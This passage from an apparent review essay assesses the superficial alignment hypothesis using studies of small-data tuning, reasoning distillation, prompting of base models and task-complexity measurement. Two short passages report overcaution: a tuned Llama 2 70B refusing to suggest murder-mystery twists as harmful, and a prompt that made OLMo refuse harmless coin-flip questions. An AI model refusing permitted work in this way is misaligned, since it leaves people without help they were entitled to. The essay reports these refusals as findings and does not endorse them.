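Another problem is that only Alpaca shares LIMA's base model. GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 differ from LIMA in both pretraining and tuning, so we can't tell which caused their wins and losses. The human study also left out the untuned LLaMA, so it doesn't show how much the 1,000 examples added. Its one controlled result is that a small, carefully curated dataset beat a large one on the same base model. That is useful evidence about data quality, but it is compatible with almost any view of what tuning does.

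Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, supplied the missing benchmarks. They took base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and tuned them on growing sets of examples: 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and so on until the data ran out. For mathematics they used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 7,500 training examples. For multi-step reasoning they used 2,700 questions such as which government position the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* held, where a model must first identify Shirley Temple. They also covered coding and instruction following. On every task, the score $P$ roughly followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

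$$P = a\,D^{1/b}.$$

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the fit gives $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$. The curve passes through about 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500, so each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by about 1.35. The multiplier is about 1.34 for multi-step questions but only 1.10 for coding, so Llama 3's coding results are close to what the hypothesis predicts. Llama 2 7B, which started as a much weaker coder, has a coding multiplier of 1.38. This is roughly consistent with tuning supplying more where pretraining supplied less, though a few fitted curves can't establish it. The law must also break down at some point, since the GSM8K curve would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples.

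Pretraining still strongly affects these results. Models that started ahead stayed ahead, and the fitted curve for Llama 3 70B reaches about 69% on GSM8K with 1,000 examples, which is higher than the 8B model's score with all 7,500.

The researchers had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, sort the wrong answers by error type. Most of the improvement in formatting came within the first 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with more examples. On this evidence, the hypothesis is right about format but wrong, or at least incomplete, about reasoning and arithmetic. Raghavendra and colleagues call it an over-simplification at best.

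Their most damaging comparison for LIMA uses LIMA's own data. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 examples from the target task, and scored both on that task. They also asked GPT-4o, in LIMA's wording, which responses it preferred.

| Task | Accuracy, LIMA data (%) | Accuracy, task data (%) | Judge prefers LIMA data (%) | Judge prefers task data (%) |
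|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K mathematics | 14.7 | 46.5 | 84.4 | 0.24 |
| Multi-step questions | 21 | 36 | 20 | 57 |

On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that got far fewer problems right. Part of the accuracy gap may come from format, since only the task-tuned copy had seen how GSM8K solutions are laid out. Even so, the preference rate is poor evidence that 1,000 general examples suffice for mathematics, because the judge can strongly prefer a much less accurate model. Imitations of ChatGPT had misled Gudibande and colleagues' crowd workers in much the same way.

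Defenders of the hypothesis can reply to the power law that LIMA claims only that a small set of examples should tune a model sufficiently. Raghavendra and colleagues take the hypothesis to imply that a small set will saturate performance, so that more examples won't help. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) restates the hypothesis in terms of program length. Its definition includes a target score because the last few points on a task may need a great deal of information even when a good score needs little.

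This is a fair reading of the word "sufficiently". But if the hypothesis allows tuning to raise a model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 36% to 62%, it supports the claim that capabilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining only with a separate argument that the model had already gained the capability behind the extra 26 points in pretraining. The power law can't show this, because accuracy would rise whether tuning adds capability or surfaces it, as with OLMoE Instruct's benchmark average.

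### What a small training set can carry

The claim that 1,000 examples can't hold much knowledge is safest when it refers to breadth of knowledge. LIMA's 750,000 training tokens are roughly half a million English words, enough for thousands of facts, but the model also did well on subjects its examples had not prepared it for. When it was asked for a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin ridiculing a Californian power company, its routine attacked rate rises, executive pay and the company's dislike of solar panels. The training set contains no similar task, so almost all of that material must have come from pretraining.

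The claim is false for particular facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data end, and wrote two questions about each. For example, the direct question might be which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the harder one who that artist's father is. They fine-tuned the base model on the events, using the direct questions as prompts. Its accuracy on the direct questions rose from 8% to 65%, which may only be memorisation. But its accuracy on the harder questions, which were not in the training data, rose from 12% to 37%, so training on a hundred examples had added knowledge that the model could sometimes use.

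They repeated the test on a copy of the model first tuned on multi-step questions about older facts. They also tried putting each new fact in the prompt instead of training the model on it. The figures below are for the harder questions.

| Model | No new facts (%) | New facts by fine-tuning (%) | New facts in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Tuned on multi-step questions | 27 | 55 | 71 |

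Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that tuning for reasoning helps a model learn and use new facts. Their results barely support this for facts learned by fine-tuning. The tuned model starts 15 points ahead of the base model, and fine-tuning on the events raises its score by 28 points, compared with 25 for the base model. The effect is much clearer when the facts are in the prompt, where the tuned model gains 44 points and the base model 22. Pretraining can't have supplied those facts, but the model may well have learned to chain two facts together during pretraining, in which case the 2,700 tuning questions only made it do so reliably.

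This possibility is hard to classify as either a change in format or new knowledge. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and follows three of them through every stage of tuning. It argues that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. Such a change would add no facts, but it would affect more than style.

The claim is hardest to defend for skills, because a procedure such as long division can be short to describe and still very useful. A few hundred demonstrations can't teach a model the contents of a mathematics library, but they might teach it to check each step and go back when one fails.

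### Reasoning from 817 examples

Two projects in early 2025 tried this with competition mathematics. Both started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and used supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions (reasoning traces). *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 examples. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000, and its training run took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. *s1* also tested budget forcing, which either cuts the model's reasoning off at a set length or appends the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop, so that it continues. In the table, AIME24 is a set of 30 problems from a hard American school competition, and MATH500 is a broader set of 500 competition problems.

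| Model | Tuning examples | AIME24 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, as tested for LIMO | – | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 |
| Starting model, as listed for s1 | – | 26.7 | 84.0 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 |
| 32B model distilled from DeepSeek R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 |

The two AIME24 scores for the starting model differ by ten points, or three problems, so small gaps on this test mean little. That difference is far too small to explain the gains from tuning. The gains also don't depend on judges' tastes, since a program can check most of the answers.

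Both groups interpret their results as LIMA does. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model was exposed to a lot of reasoning in pretraining and that 1,000 examples activate an ability it already has. One detail in their favour is that only about 54% of the s1 traces reach a correct answer, according to the model that graded them. The student therefore can't have learned much from the answers, and probably learned a way of working through problems.

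But s1 and LIMO could use so few examples of that way of working because most of the effort went into producing and selecting them before the training run. The s1 traces came from a Google reasoning model, Gemini Flash Thinking, which scored 60% on AIME24, and the student scored just below its teacher. LIMO's solutions came partly from human experts and partly from models that included DeepSeek R1, which had learned to reason at length through large-scale reinforcement learning. Stronger models also helped choose the problems. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and kept only those that R1 and similar models often got wrong. Muennighoff and colleagues dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, then sampled for variety and for long traces. When they picked 1,000 questions at random from their pool instead, the AIME24 score fell from 50% to 37%.

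The traces taught the model more than a superficial style. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels of quality, based on how well organised they were and how often they checked their own work. Training on the best level instead of the worst raised the AIME24 score by about 15 points. In one of its solutions, LIMO checks whether 24 minutes is really 0.4 hours, recalculates and carries on. This could be called a format, since the model is copying a manner of writing, but writing this way is also how it avoids mistakes. For long reasoning, the hypothesis's distinction between format and capability therefore mostly disappears.

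The best evidence for the role of pretraining in either project comes from changing the starting model. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but Qwen1.5 had an earlier pretraining mixture with poorer mathematics and code. It reached only 10.0% on AIME24 and about 60% on MATH500, while Qwen2.5 reached 57.1% and 94.8%. So the examples did almost nothing on the harder test when the starting model was poorly prepared. The comparison doesn't fully isolate pretraining, because the developer had also tuned the two models differently. But model size can't explain the 47-point gap on AIME24, so if the gap comes from pretraining, it comes mostly from the content of the data.

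Neither group started from a base model. Their 817 and 1,000 examples came on top of the developer's earlier instruction tuning, whose size neither study reports. Even if those examples were too few to teach a skill, it doesn't follow that pretraining taught it, because the earlier tuning could have.

Training on 1,000 examples may not capture all of the available gain. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a model on all 59,000 traces in their pool, and it scored 53.3% on AIME24, compared with 50.0% for the model trained on the selected 1,000. That difference is a single problem, and their 95% interval for it runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better with the full pool. The model distilled from R1 used 800 times as many examples as s1 and scored 72.6%. Without budget forcing, s1 achieved about half of that model's gain on AIME24 and about four-fifths of it on MATH500. However, R1 was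 a stronger teacher than Gemini Flash Thinking, which s1 learned from, so the number of examples doesn't account for all of the remaining gap.

Budget forcing accounts for the rest of s1's score, but it is less impressive than the curve of accuracy rising with thinking time suggests. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) finds that most of the rise comes from capping the model's reasoning, which lowers accuracy at short thinking times. Models trained with reinforcement learning, by contrast, exceed their earlier peak accuracy as they learn to reason for longer.

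### Two million examples in an open recipe

Developers who publish their full recipes use far more data than LIMA did. Ettinger and colleagues tuned Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of their model, on about 2.27 million supervised examples at 7B and 2.25 million at 32B, followed by 200,000 preference pairs and about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long reasoning trace, is the closer counterpart to LIMA. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Instruct recipe, reports that it has 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. The supervised examples alone are about 2,100 times as many as LIMA's 1,000.

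These totals overstate the variety somewhat. The largest part of the Think data, about 753,000 mathematics examples, repeats each problem 16 times with different solutions, which leaves roughly 47,000 distinct problems. Much of the data is also there to cover more kinds of task. In trials on an earlier Olmo model, the developers started from 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 of one other kind at a time. Adding prompts with precise constraints on the response nearly doubled the score on IFEval, a test of following such constraints, from 35.7 to 70.4, but didn't change the score on a mathematics benchmark. A defender of the hypothesis could argue that each skill still needed only a little training. The Olmo trials don't rule this out, since they don't show how few examples of each kind would have been enough.

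The Olmo developers found that imitation eventually stopped helping. When they tuned their supervised Think model further on traces from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, its performance got worse. They then paired such traces with poor responses from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and preference tuning on these pairs improved performance. The 32B model's score on the 2025 AIME problems rose from 66.2% after supervised tuning to 70.7% after preference tuning, 72.5% after reinforcement learning, and 78.1% after a longer reinforcement learning run. Performance on some tests was still rising when the compute ran out. Imitation stopped helping well before the model stopped improving, so a plateau like the one in LIMA's 7B experiments may reflect the limits of copying good answers rather than the limits of what tuning can add.

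## What prompting alone gets from an untuned model

Tuning on even 1,000 examples changes a model's weights, so a sceptic can argue that the examples taught it something. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so if a base model answers well after reading instructions or a few worked examples (in-context learning), it can only be drawing on the prompt and what it learned in pretraining. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used this argument to defend the superficial alignment hypothesis in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They first measured how often tuning changes a model's choice of token, then tried to get the tuned behaviour from base models with a prompt.

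### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

The measurement has four steps:

1. The tuned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable next token.
2. At each position, the base model reads the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and gives every possible next token a probability.
3. The researchers look up where the tuned model's actual choice falls in the base model's ranking.
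4. They call the position unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

On average over 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tuned model's tokens were the base model's top-ranked token, and 92.2% were in its top three. The other 7.8% were shifted, meaning they fell outside the top three. Lin and colleagues reported that 5 to 7% of tokens were shifted for three pairs of 7B models, two of them tuned on demonstrations alone.

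One example asks who created Superman. The chat version of Llama 2 thanks the user for asking, then names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, "two American comic book artists and writers". After "comic book", the tuned model gave "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. The base model gave "writers" 58% and ranked "artists" third at 13%, so the position counts as marginal, although either word would fit. Shifted tokens were mostly words of style and caution, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "Remember", while factual words were mostly at unshifted positions. The shifts also cluster near the start of a response and become rarer as it goes on.

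The chat model's prompt included a long instruction to be respectful, honest and safe, while the base model's prompt contained only the question in a plain template. Some of the cautious words may come from that instruction rather than from tuning, so the count may overstate what tuning changed.

Results for newer models are similar. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports that 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data, with smaller changes after reinforcement learning. *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that a base model and a reference model agree on the top token 93% of the time on easy problems and 91% on hard ones.

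### Twenty decisions in a 400-token response

Lin and colleagues take the small share of shifted tokens as direct support for the view that tuning is superficial. But in their comparison, the base model only predicts each next token of a response that the tuned model wrote. Once the text reads "The Superman cartoon character was created by", the base model only has to supply the name. On its own, it might have written a second quiz question. The tuned model's earlier tokens probably also explain why the shifts fade as the response gets longer. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) suggests that a longer context gradually compensates for the difference between the two models.

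In a 400-token response, a shifted share of 5% means 20 decisions where the tuned model chose a token outside the base model's top three. At each of them, the base model thinks at least three other tokens are as likely or likelier, so it gives the chosen one a probability of at most a quarter. Even if someone supplied the rest of the response, the chance of the base model sampling all 20 tokens would be at most

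$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{20} \approx 10^{-12}.$$

The chance of a good answer is higher than this, since many other responses would do as well. But it shows how little we can infer from "95% the same" about what the base model would write. Going by the unshifted share, if disagreements were evenly spread, a base model that followed its own first choices would depart from the tuned model's response after three or four tokens, and the percentages would no longer describe its output.

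*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess. A weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but finding and correcting the other 5% could be very complicated.

Single tokens can also decide the substance of an answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took GPT-3.5 responses, swapped in other likely tokens at each position, and sampled many continuations. In one case, the most common answer switched abruptly at the 34th token from the correct one, Robin Tunney, to a wrong one, Mia Sara. Some of the decisive tokens were punctuation marks, so a token that looks stylistic may also change what the answer says. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows similar switches in grade-school mathematics.

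In *Nudging* (2024), Fei, Razeghi and Singh tested how much a few tokens from a tuned model help a base model. The base model wrote the response, but a small tuned model supplied the next word whenever the base model's top token had a probability below 0.3. With Google's Gemma 2 models, the 27B base model averaged 12.4% on 11 benchmarks and the 2B tuned model averaged 55.7%. Together they averaged 70.3%, close to the tuned 27B model's 74.4%, though the small model wrote only about 5% of the tokens. On a task that requires joining the last letters of several words, the two models scored 6.7% and 4.7% alone and 86% together.

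So a few tokens can make a very large difference, which weakens the case that tuning is superficial because it changes few tokens. But the same experiment also supports the view that most of the ability came from pretraining. Using a larger tuned model to supply the words hardly helped, while using a larger base model helped a great deal. Some of the gap remained on grade-school mathematics, where the pair scored 74.6% and the tuned 27B model 85.4%.

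### URIAL's three examples

For their second experiment, Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed 1,011-token prompt called URIAL. It contains a system prompt, which gives general instructions on how an assistant should behave, and three questions with answers. The questions are about how to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and types of renewable energy. The answers open warmly, list numbered points where appropriate, and close with a short summary or an offer of further help.

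The test set had 1,000 instructions, of which 800 were ordinary and 200 were harmful or adversarial. GPT-4 graded responses to the ordinary instructions for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, each from 1 to 5. ChatGPT graded responses to the harmful or adversarial instructions for safety. The table shows averages over all six scores.

| Base model | Question only | URIAL | Official tuned version |
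|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

ChatGPT scored 4.75. The tuned Llama 2 7B's lead comes almost entirely from its safety score. Excluding safety, URIAL averages 4.34 and the tuned model 4.36. People who compared responses to 100 of the instructions preferred URIAL to the tuned Mistral model 20% of the time, preferred the tuned model 9% of the time, and called the rest ties.

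The tuned models sometimes lost because tuning had made them worse. Asked for a twist in a murder mystery, the tuned 70B Llama refused, saying such stories could cause harm. With URIAL, the base model offered ten twists. Five of them repeat one idea, that the killer is someone the reader had taken for a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. GPT-4 still gave the list full marks for depth, which suggests that answers earned high grades for looking thorough, much as they did with LIMA.

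The URIAL prompt does less well on benchmarks with fixed answers. Fei and colleagues tested it on their 11 benchmarks, and it raised the 70B Llama 2 model's average from 33.8% to 47.6%, about 60% of the way to the tuned model's 56.7%. It lowered the average of OLMo 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, from 28.9% to 16.2%. The prompt made OLMo refuse harmless questions, including every question in a test about coin flips. Lin and colleagues themselves say that mathematics, coding and agent tasks may still need tuning.

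### Stronger models and second questions

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more base models, including the base version of GPT-4. It used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10.

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, tuned |
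|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat official tuning on first answers only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested themselves. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the tuned 70B model's first-answer score rose by 1.6 points, while the prompted base model's rose by only 0.1. The scores can't show whether Meta's later tuning accounts for most of the tuned model's improvement or a fixed prompt misses more of what a stronger base model can do.

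Part of URIAL's success also came from how Lin and colleagues sampled the responses, always taking the most probable token and penalising repetition. With those settings, a later Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 for the tuned version. More random sampling could ruin the unprompted base model's answers but barely affected the tuned model's. So tuning adds reliability when sampling settings allow less likely tokens.

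Adding examples to the prompt helped, but scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, even though the newest models could fit over 200 in their context. Searching for the best extra examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version, but the researchers had used MT-Bench itself to choose those examples.

Official tuned models were trained on far more data than any prompt contains, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples. With Mistral, the two methods gave almost identical first-answer scores up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning kept improving beyond that. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better from 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompt. This is good evidence that instruction tuning on small amounts of data does roughly what a prompt does.

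Second answers in a conversation are the exception. The examples were all single exchanges, and adding more of them to the prompt made second answers worse, eventually worse than with no prompt, while fine-tuning on them made second answers better. Prompted models seem to copy the pattern of the examples too literally. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three URIAL examples to two exchanges each, Llama 3.1 8B's second-answer score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well short of the tuned model's 7.73. The original prompt therefore accounted for part of the gap.

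### Following instructions after training on poems

Hewitt and colleagues asked how little it takes to make a base model follow instructions. Most of their experiments changed the model's weights, but the training data lacked something that instruction tuning is supposed to need.

The first experiment fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's responses without the instructions, so the training never showed which response belonged to which request. In automatic comparisons corrected for length, this model's answers beat those of an ordinary instruction-tuned model 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model's answers did so 2.4% of the time. Replacing the labels that mark the user's and assistant's turns with meaningless ones made little difference.

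The base model could apparently already match answers to requests. Hewitt and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the right response and to a response meant for another request. The right one was more probable 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. Base models fail to answer because other continuations, such as another question, are more probable than either response. Making responses in general more probable is therefore enough to produce the right one. Prompting has a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues found that giving Llama 3.1 8B three answers without their questions worked nearly as well as giving it complete examples, with scores of 6.83 and 6.95.

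In the second experiment, each model trained on only one kind of task. The judge preferred a model trained on 571 poems to the instruction-tuned model 22.9% of the time, and one trained on grade-school mathematics 23.7% of the time. Both models gave ordinary prose answers to ordinary questions. But the model trained on chess games answered almost everything with a chess game.

The last experiment used no training. Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the base model's probability for each next token $w$, given the text so far $x$, by one from a hand-written set of rules:

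$$p(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\;p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to one. The first rule makes ending the response more likely as it gets longer. The second changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example making "I" less likely because the base model often used it to begin a refusal. The third penalises tokens that the response has already used. The combined model won 24.4% of comparisons, and dropping any one rule brought this down to between 10% and 16%.

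A win rate near a quarter is a low standard. When asked how US states got their names, the model with rules described the country's size and its first European settlers. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, these experiments mainly raise how often the model attempts a task, and provide little evidence of how often it succeeds. They show convincingly that it takes little to get a base model to answer requests in general. Llama 2's pretraining data may have included instructions, but the researchers got similar results with a version of OLMo whose developers had not deliberately included any.

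### Prompted and tuned models across tasks

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) compared instruction-tuned models with prompted base models on 21 tasks with expected answers, from translation to logic puzzles. They tuned 90 models, starting from Llama 2 and Mistral. The standard recipe used 20,000 examples from 37 language tasks. The tuned models answered without examples, while the base models' prompts included examples from the training set of the task being tested. The table gives some of the accuracy scores for Llama 2 13B.

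| Task | In the tuning data? | Chance (%) | Base, no examples (%) | Base, with examples (%) | Tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | Yes | 33 | 34 | 37 | 81 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Yes | 50 | 42 | 65 | 82 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | No | 33 | 37 | 64 | 61 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | No | 25 | 1 | 58 | 51 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | No | 14 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

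On all six tasks of types absent from the tuning data, the prompted base model did slightly better than the tuned one. Where examples did not help the base model, as with shuffled objects, tuning did not help either. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits what tuned models can do, with some added influence from the tuning data. They rely heavily on a significant correlation between the scores of prompted and tuned models. That is rather weak support, because some tasks are harder than others for any model, so the scores would correlate even if tuning raised all of them. The similar scores on the six unfamiliar tasks are much better evidence.

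SNLI fits the conclusion less well. The base model scored close to chance with examples in the prompt and 81% after tuning. The tuning data included SNLI, so the model may simply have learned the task. It may instead have had the ability before tuning, but prompting wasn't enough to bring it out.

The choice of prompt can reverse a comparison between base and tuned models. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, asked models to reason through GSM8K problems without examples. The base models did better than their tuned versions, by as much as 32.67% for Llama 3 70B. With examples in the prompt, the tuned models matched or overtook them. A difference that a few examples can remove is weak evidence of how much mathematics either model knows.

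### What a working prompt proves

A prompt that reliably gets good answers from a base model shows that the model can give them without any change to its weights. This ability meets Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, which allows an evaluator to choose the prompt. The evidence that the ability comes from pretraining is strongest for the knowledge in conversational answers. None of URIAL's three examples mentions Superman or murder mysteries, so what the base models wrote about them must have come from pretraining.

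The style of the answers came partly from tuned assistants, because Lin and colleagues drew on knowledge of how those assistants respond when they wrote the prompt. They adapted the system prompt from Llama 2's chat version. They copied the numbered lists from ChatGPT and similar models, which they suspect learned the habit from human feedback. They also added the kind of stylistic words that their token analysis had identified. Plain worked examples raised Llama 2 7B's average score only from 2.90 to 3.18, while the restyled examples and system prompt raised it to 4.33. URIAL's prompt, at about a thousand tokens, therefore gives an untuned model some of what earlier models learned through preference training.

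In 2022, nobody knew as much about how tuned assistants talk, and the best prompt that Ouyang and colleagues found for GPT-3 still left it well behind InstructGPT. URIAL shows that a better prompt existed for later base models, but not that anyone would have found it without tuned models to copy. The poetry experiment is less affected by this problem, since poems don't show how an assistant talks, but it recovers much less of the quality.

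A failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt may exist or the ability may appear only after a change to the weights. Bigoulaeva and colleagues' results include a likely example. On MNLI, a task much like SNLI, the base model scored 41.5% with examples in its prompt. Tuning on other kinds of language task, with every inference task left out, raised the score to 51.2%, and adding MNLI to that mix raised it to 64.8%. The first gain is hard to attribute to training in inference, so the model could probably already do more than it did when prompted. The second gain could come from new learning, from surfacing more of what the model had already learned, or from both, and prompting can't determine which.

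## Measuring how much information tuning adds

A thousand training examples and a thousand-token prompt are both small next to pretraining, but they are hard to compare with each other. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put them on one scale by asking how many bits long a program must be to reach a given score on a task when it can use a model's weights. If a very short program is enough, they argue, the weights must already hold most of what the task requires.

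### Task complexity

A task $T$ consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability distribution $p$ over the inputs, and a scoring function $S$. In grade-school mathematics, an input $x$ might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?" The distribution $p$ says how often each problem comes up, and $S(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer $y$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, so "five" earns 1. A program $P$ reads a problem and writes an answer $P(x)$. Its score is its average over problems:

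$$\text{score}_T(P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[S(x,P(x))\big].$$

A program that solves nine problems in ten scores 0.9. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that gets there:

$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}.$$

For grade-school mathematics at 90%, this number is presumably very large, because the program has to contain everything needed to read English, plan a solution and calculate. The conditional version, $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$, has the same definition except that the program can also use a model's weights $\theta$, which don't count towards its length. The difference is the information the model holds about the task:

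$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta).$$

As an invented example, suppose the shortest program is a billion bits long without access to the model and 10,000 bits long with it. The model would then hold all but 10,000 of the billion bits.

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many tasks of practical interest, $C(T_\delta)$ is high and $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ is low. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled threshold between low and high, so they plot the trade-off between length and score instead.

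No algorithm can compute either complexity exactly. The length of any working program is an upper bound on $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$, but a shorter program may exist. Nobody has a useful estimate of $C(T_\delta)$, because that would require a very short program that does mathematics without a pretrained model. The experiments therefore address only $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$. The quantity closest to the everyday idea of a capability being "already there", $I(T_\delta;\theta)$, remains unmeasured.

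### Prompts, examples and adapters as programs

The researchers built three kinds of program. One kind stores a compressed prompt, unpacks it and puts it in front of every problem. Compressing the prompt with the model itself takes about $-\log_2 q$ bits for a token to which the model assigns probability $q$. This is the pretraining loss measured in bits, so text that the model predicts well takes almost no bits to store.

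Another kind of program stores training examples, compressed in the same way. It unpacks a batch, updates the model's weights on it, and moves on to the next. The last kind stores an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the researchers trained beforehand, and adds it to the frozen model. The usual adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product $AB$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the thinnest version trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each number counts as 16 bits, or fewer in a variant where training also sets how coarsely the numbers are rounded.

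The length of a program is the size of its Python script plus the size of whatever it stores. Software libraries don't count, including the code that runs the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that switching to a different programming language or set of libraries changes every complexity by at most a fixed constant. This bound is much less useful for a program of 500 bytes than for one of several megabytes, since the constant could easily be larger than the smaller program. Leaving out the libraries matters less when comparing two models that run on the same ones.

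### What 545 bytes can do

The experiments used SmolLM3, a 3B model from Hugging Face, and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3. With no adaptation, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The script that runs a model with an empty prompt is already 2,952 bits long, so the improvement required only about 1,400 more bits.

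Teaching a model arithmetic would take more than 176 bytes, so this is among the clearest cases of a surfaced capability in the literature. However, the starting scores are so low that much of the gain must come from getting the model to attempt the problem and finish with a recognisable answer.

Translation from English to French behaved similarly. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Following precise constraints, which IFEval tests, took far more bits. All three models needed slightly over $10^7$ bits, about 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best IFEval scores.

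Higher scores require much longer programs. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, six points more than it reached with a program nearly 280 times shorter. The largest programs barely improved on 78.4%. This fits Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that accuracy keeps rising slowly with more examples.

Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, compressed training examples at medium lengths, and adapters among the longest. The researchers tried combining stored examples with a few trained parameters, but this didn't beat the separate methods. They say this may mean that their bounds are tight, or only that this combination was a poor idea.

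### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then repeated the measurement on one model, Olmo 3 7B, at different stages of training. With random weights, no program they tried took the model above 1.1% on GSM8K or 26.6% on IFEval. With pretrained weights, the best programs reached 67.6% on GSM8K at $5\times10^6$ bits (about 600 kilobytes) and 68.5% on IFEval at $2.5\times10^7$ bits (about 3 megabytes). With post-trained weights, making programs longer than $10^4$ bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly changed the scores. The measured length of a good mathematics program was therefore roughly 500 times shorter after post-training than after pretraining alone.

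The apparently much larger fall for SmolLM3 is misleading. The pretrained model's GSM8K score levelled off, at 58.4%, only with a program of $5\times10^{10}$ bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take up the same space, so the program stores a whole fine-tuned model. The training data behind such a model compress to about $3\times10^7$ bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training run should, in principle, reach the same score in about 4 megabytes. The claim that pretrained models can require gigabytes to reach their best performance therefore mostly reflects loose upper bounds.

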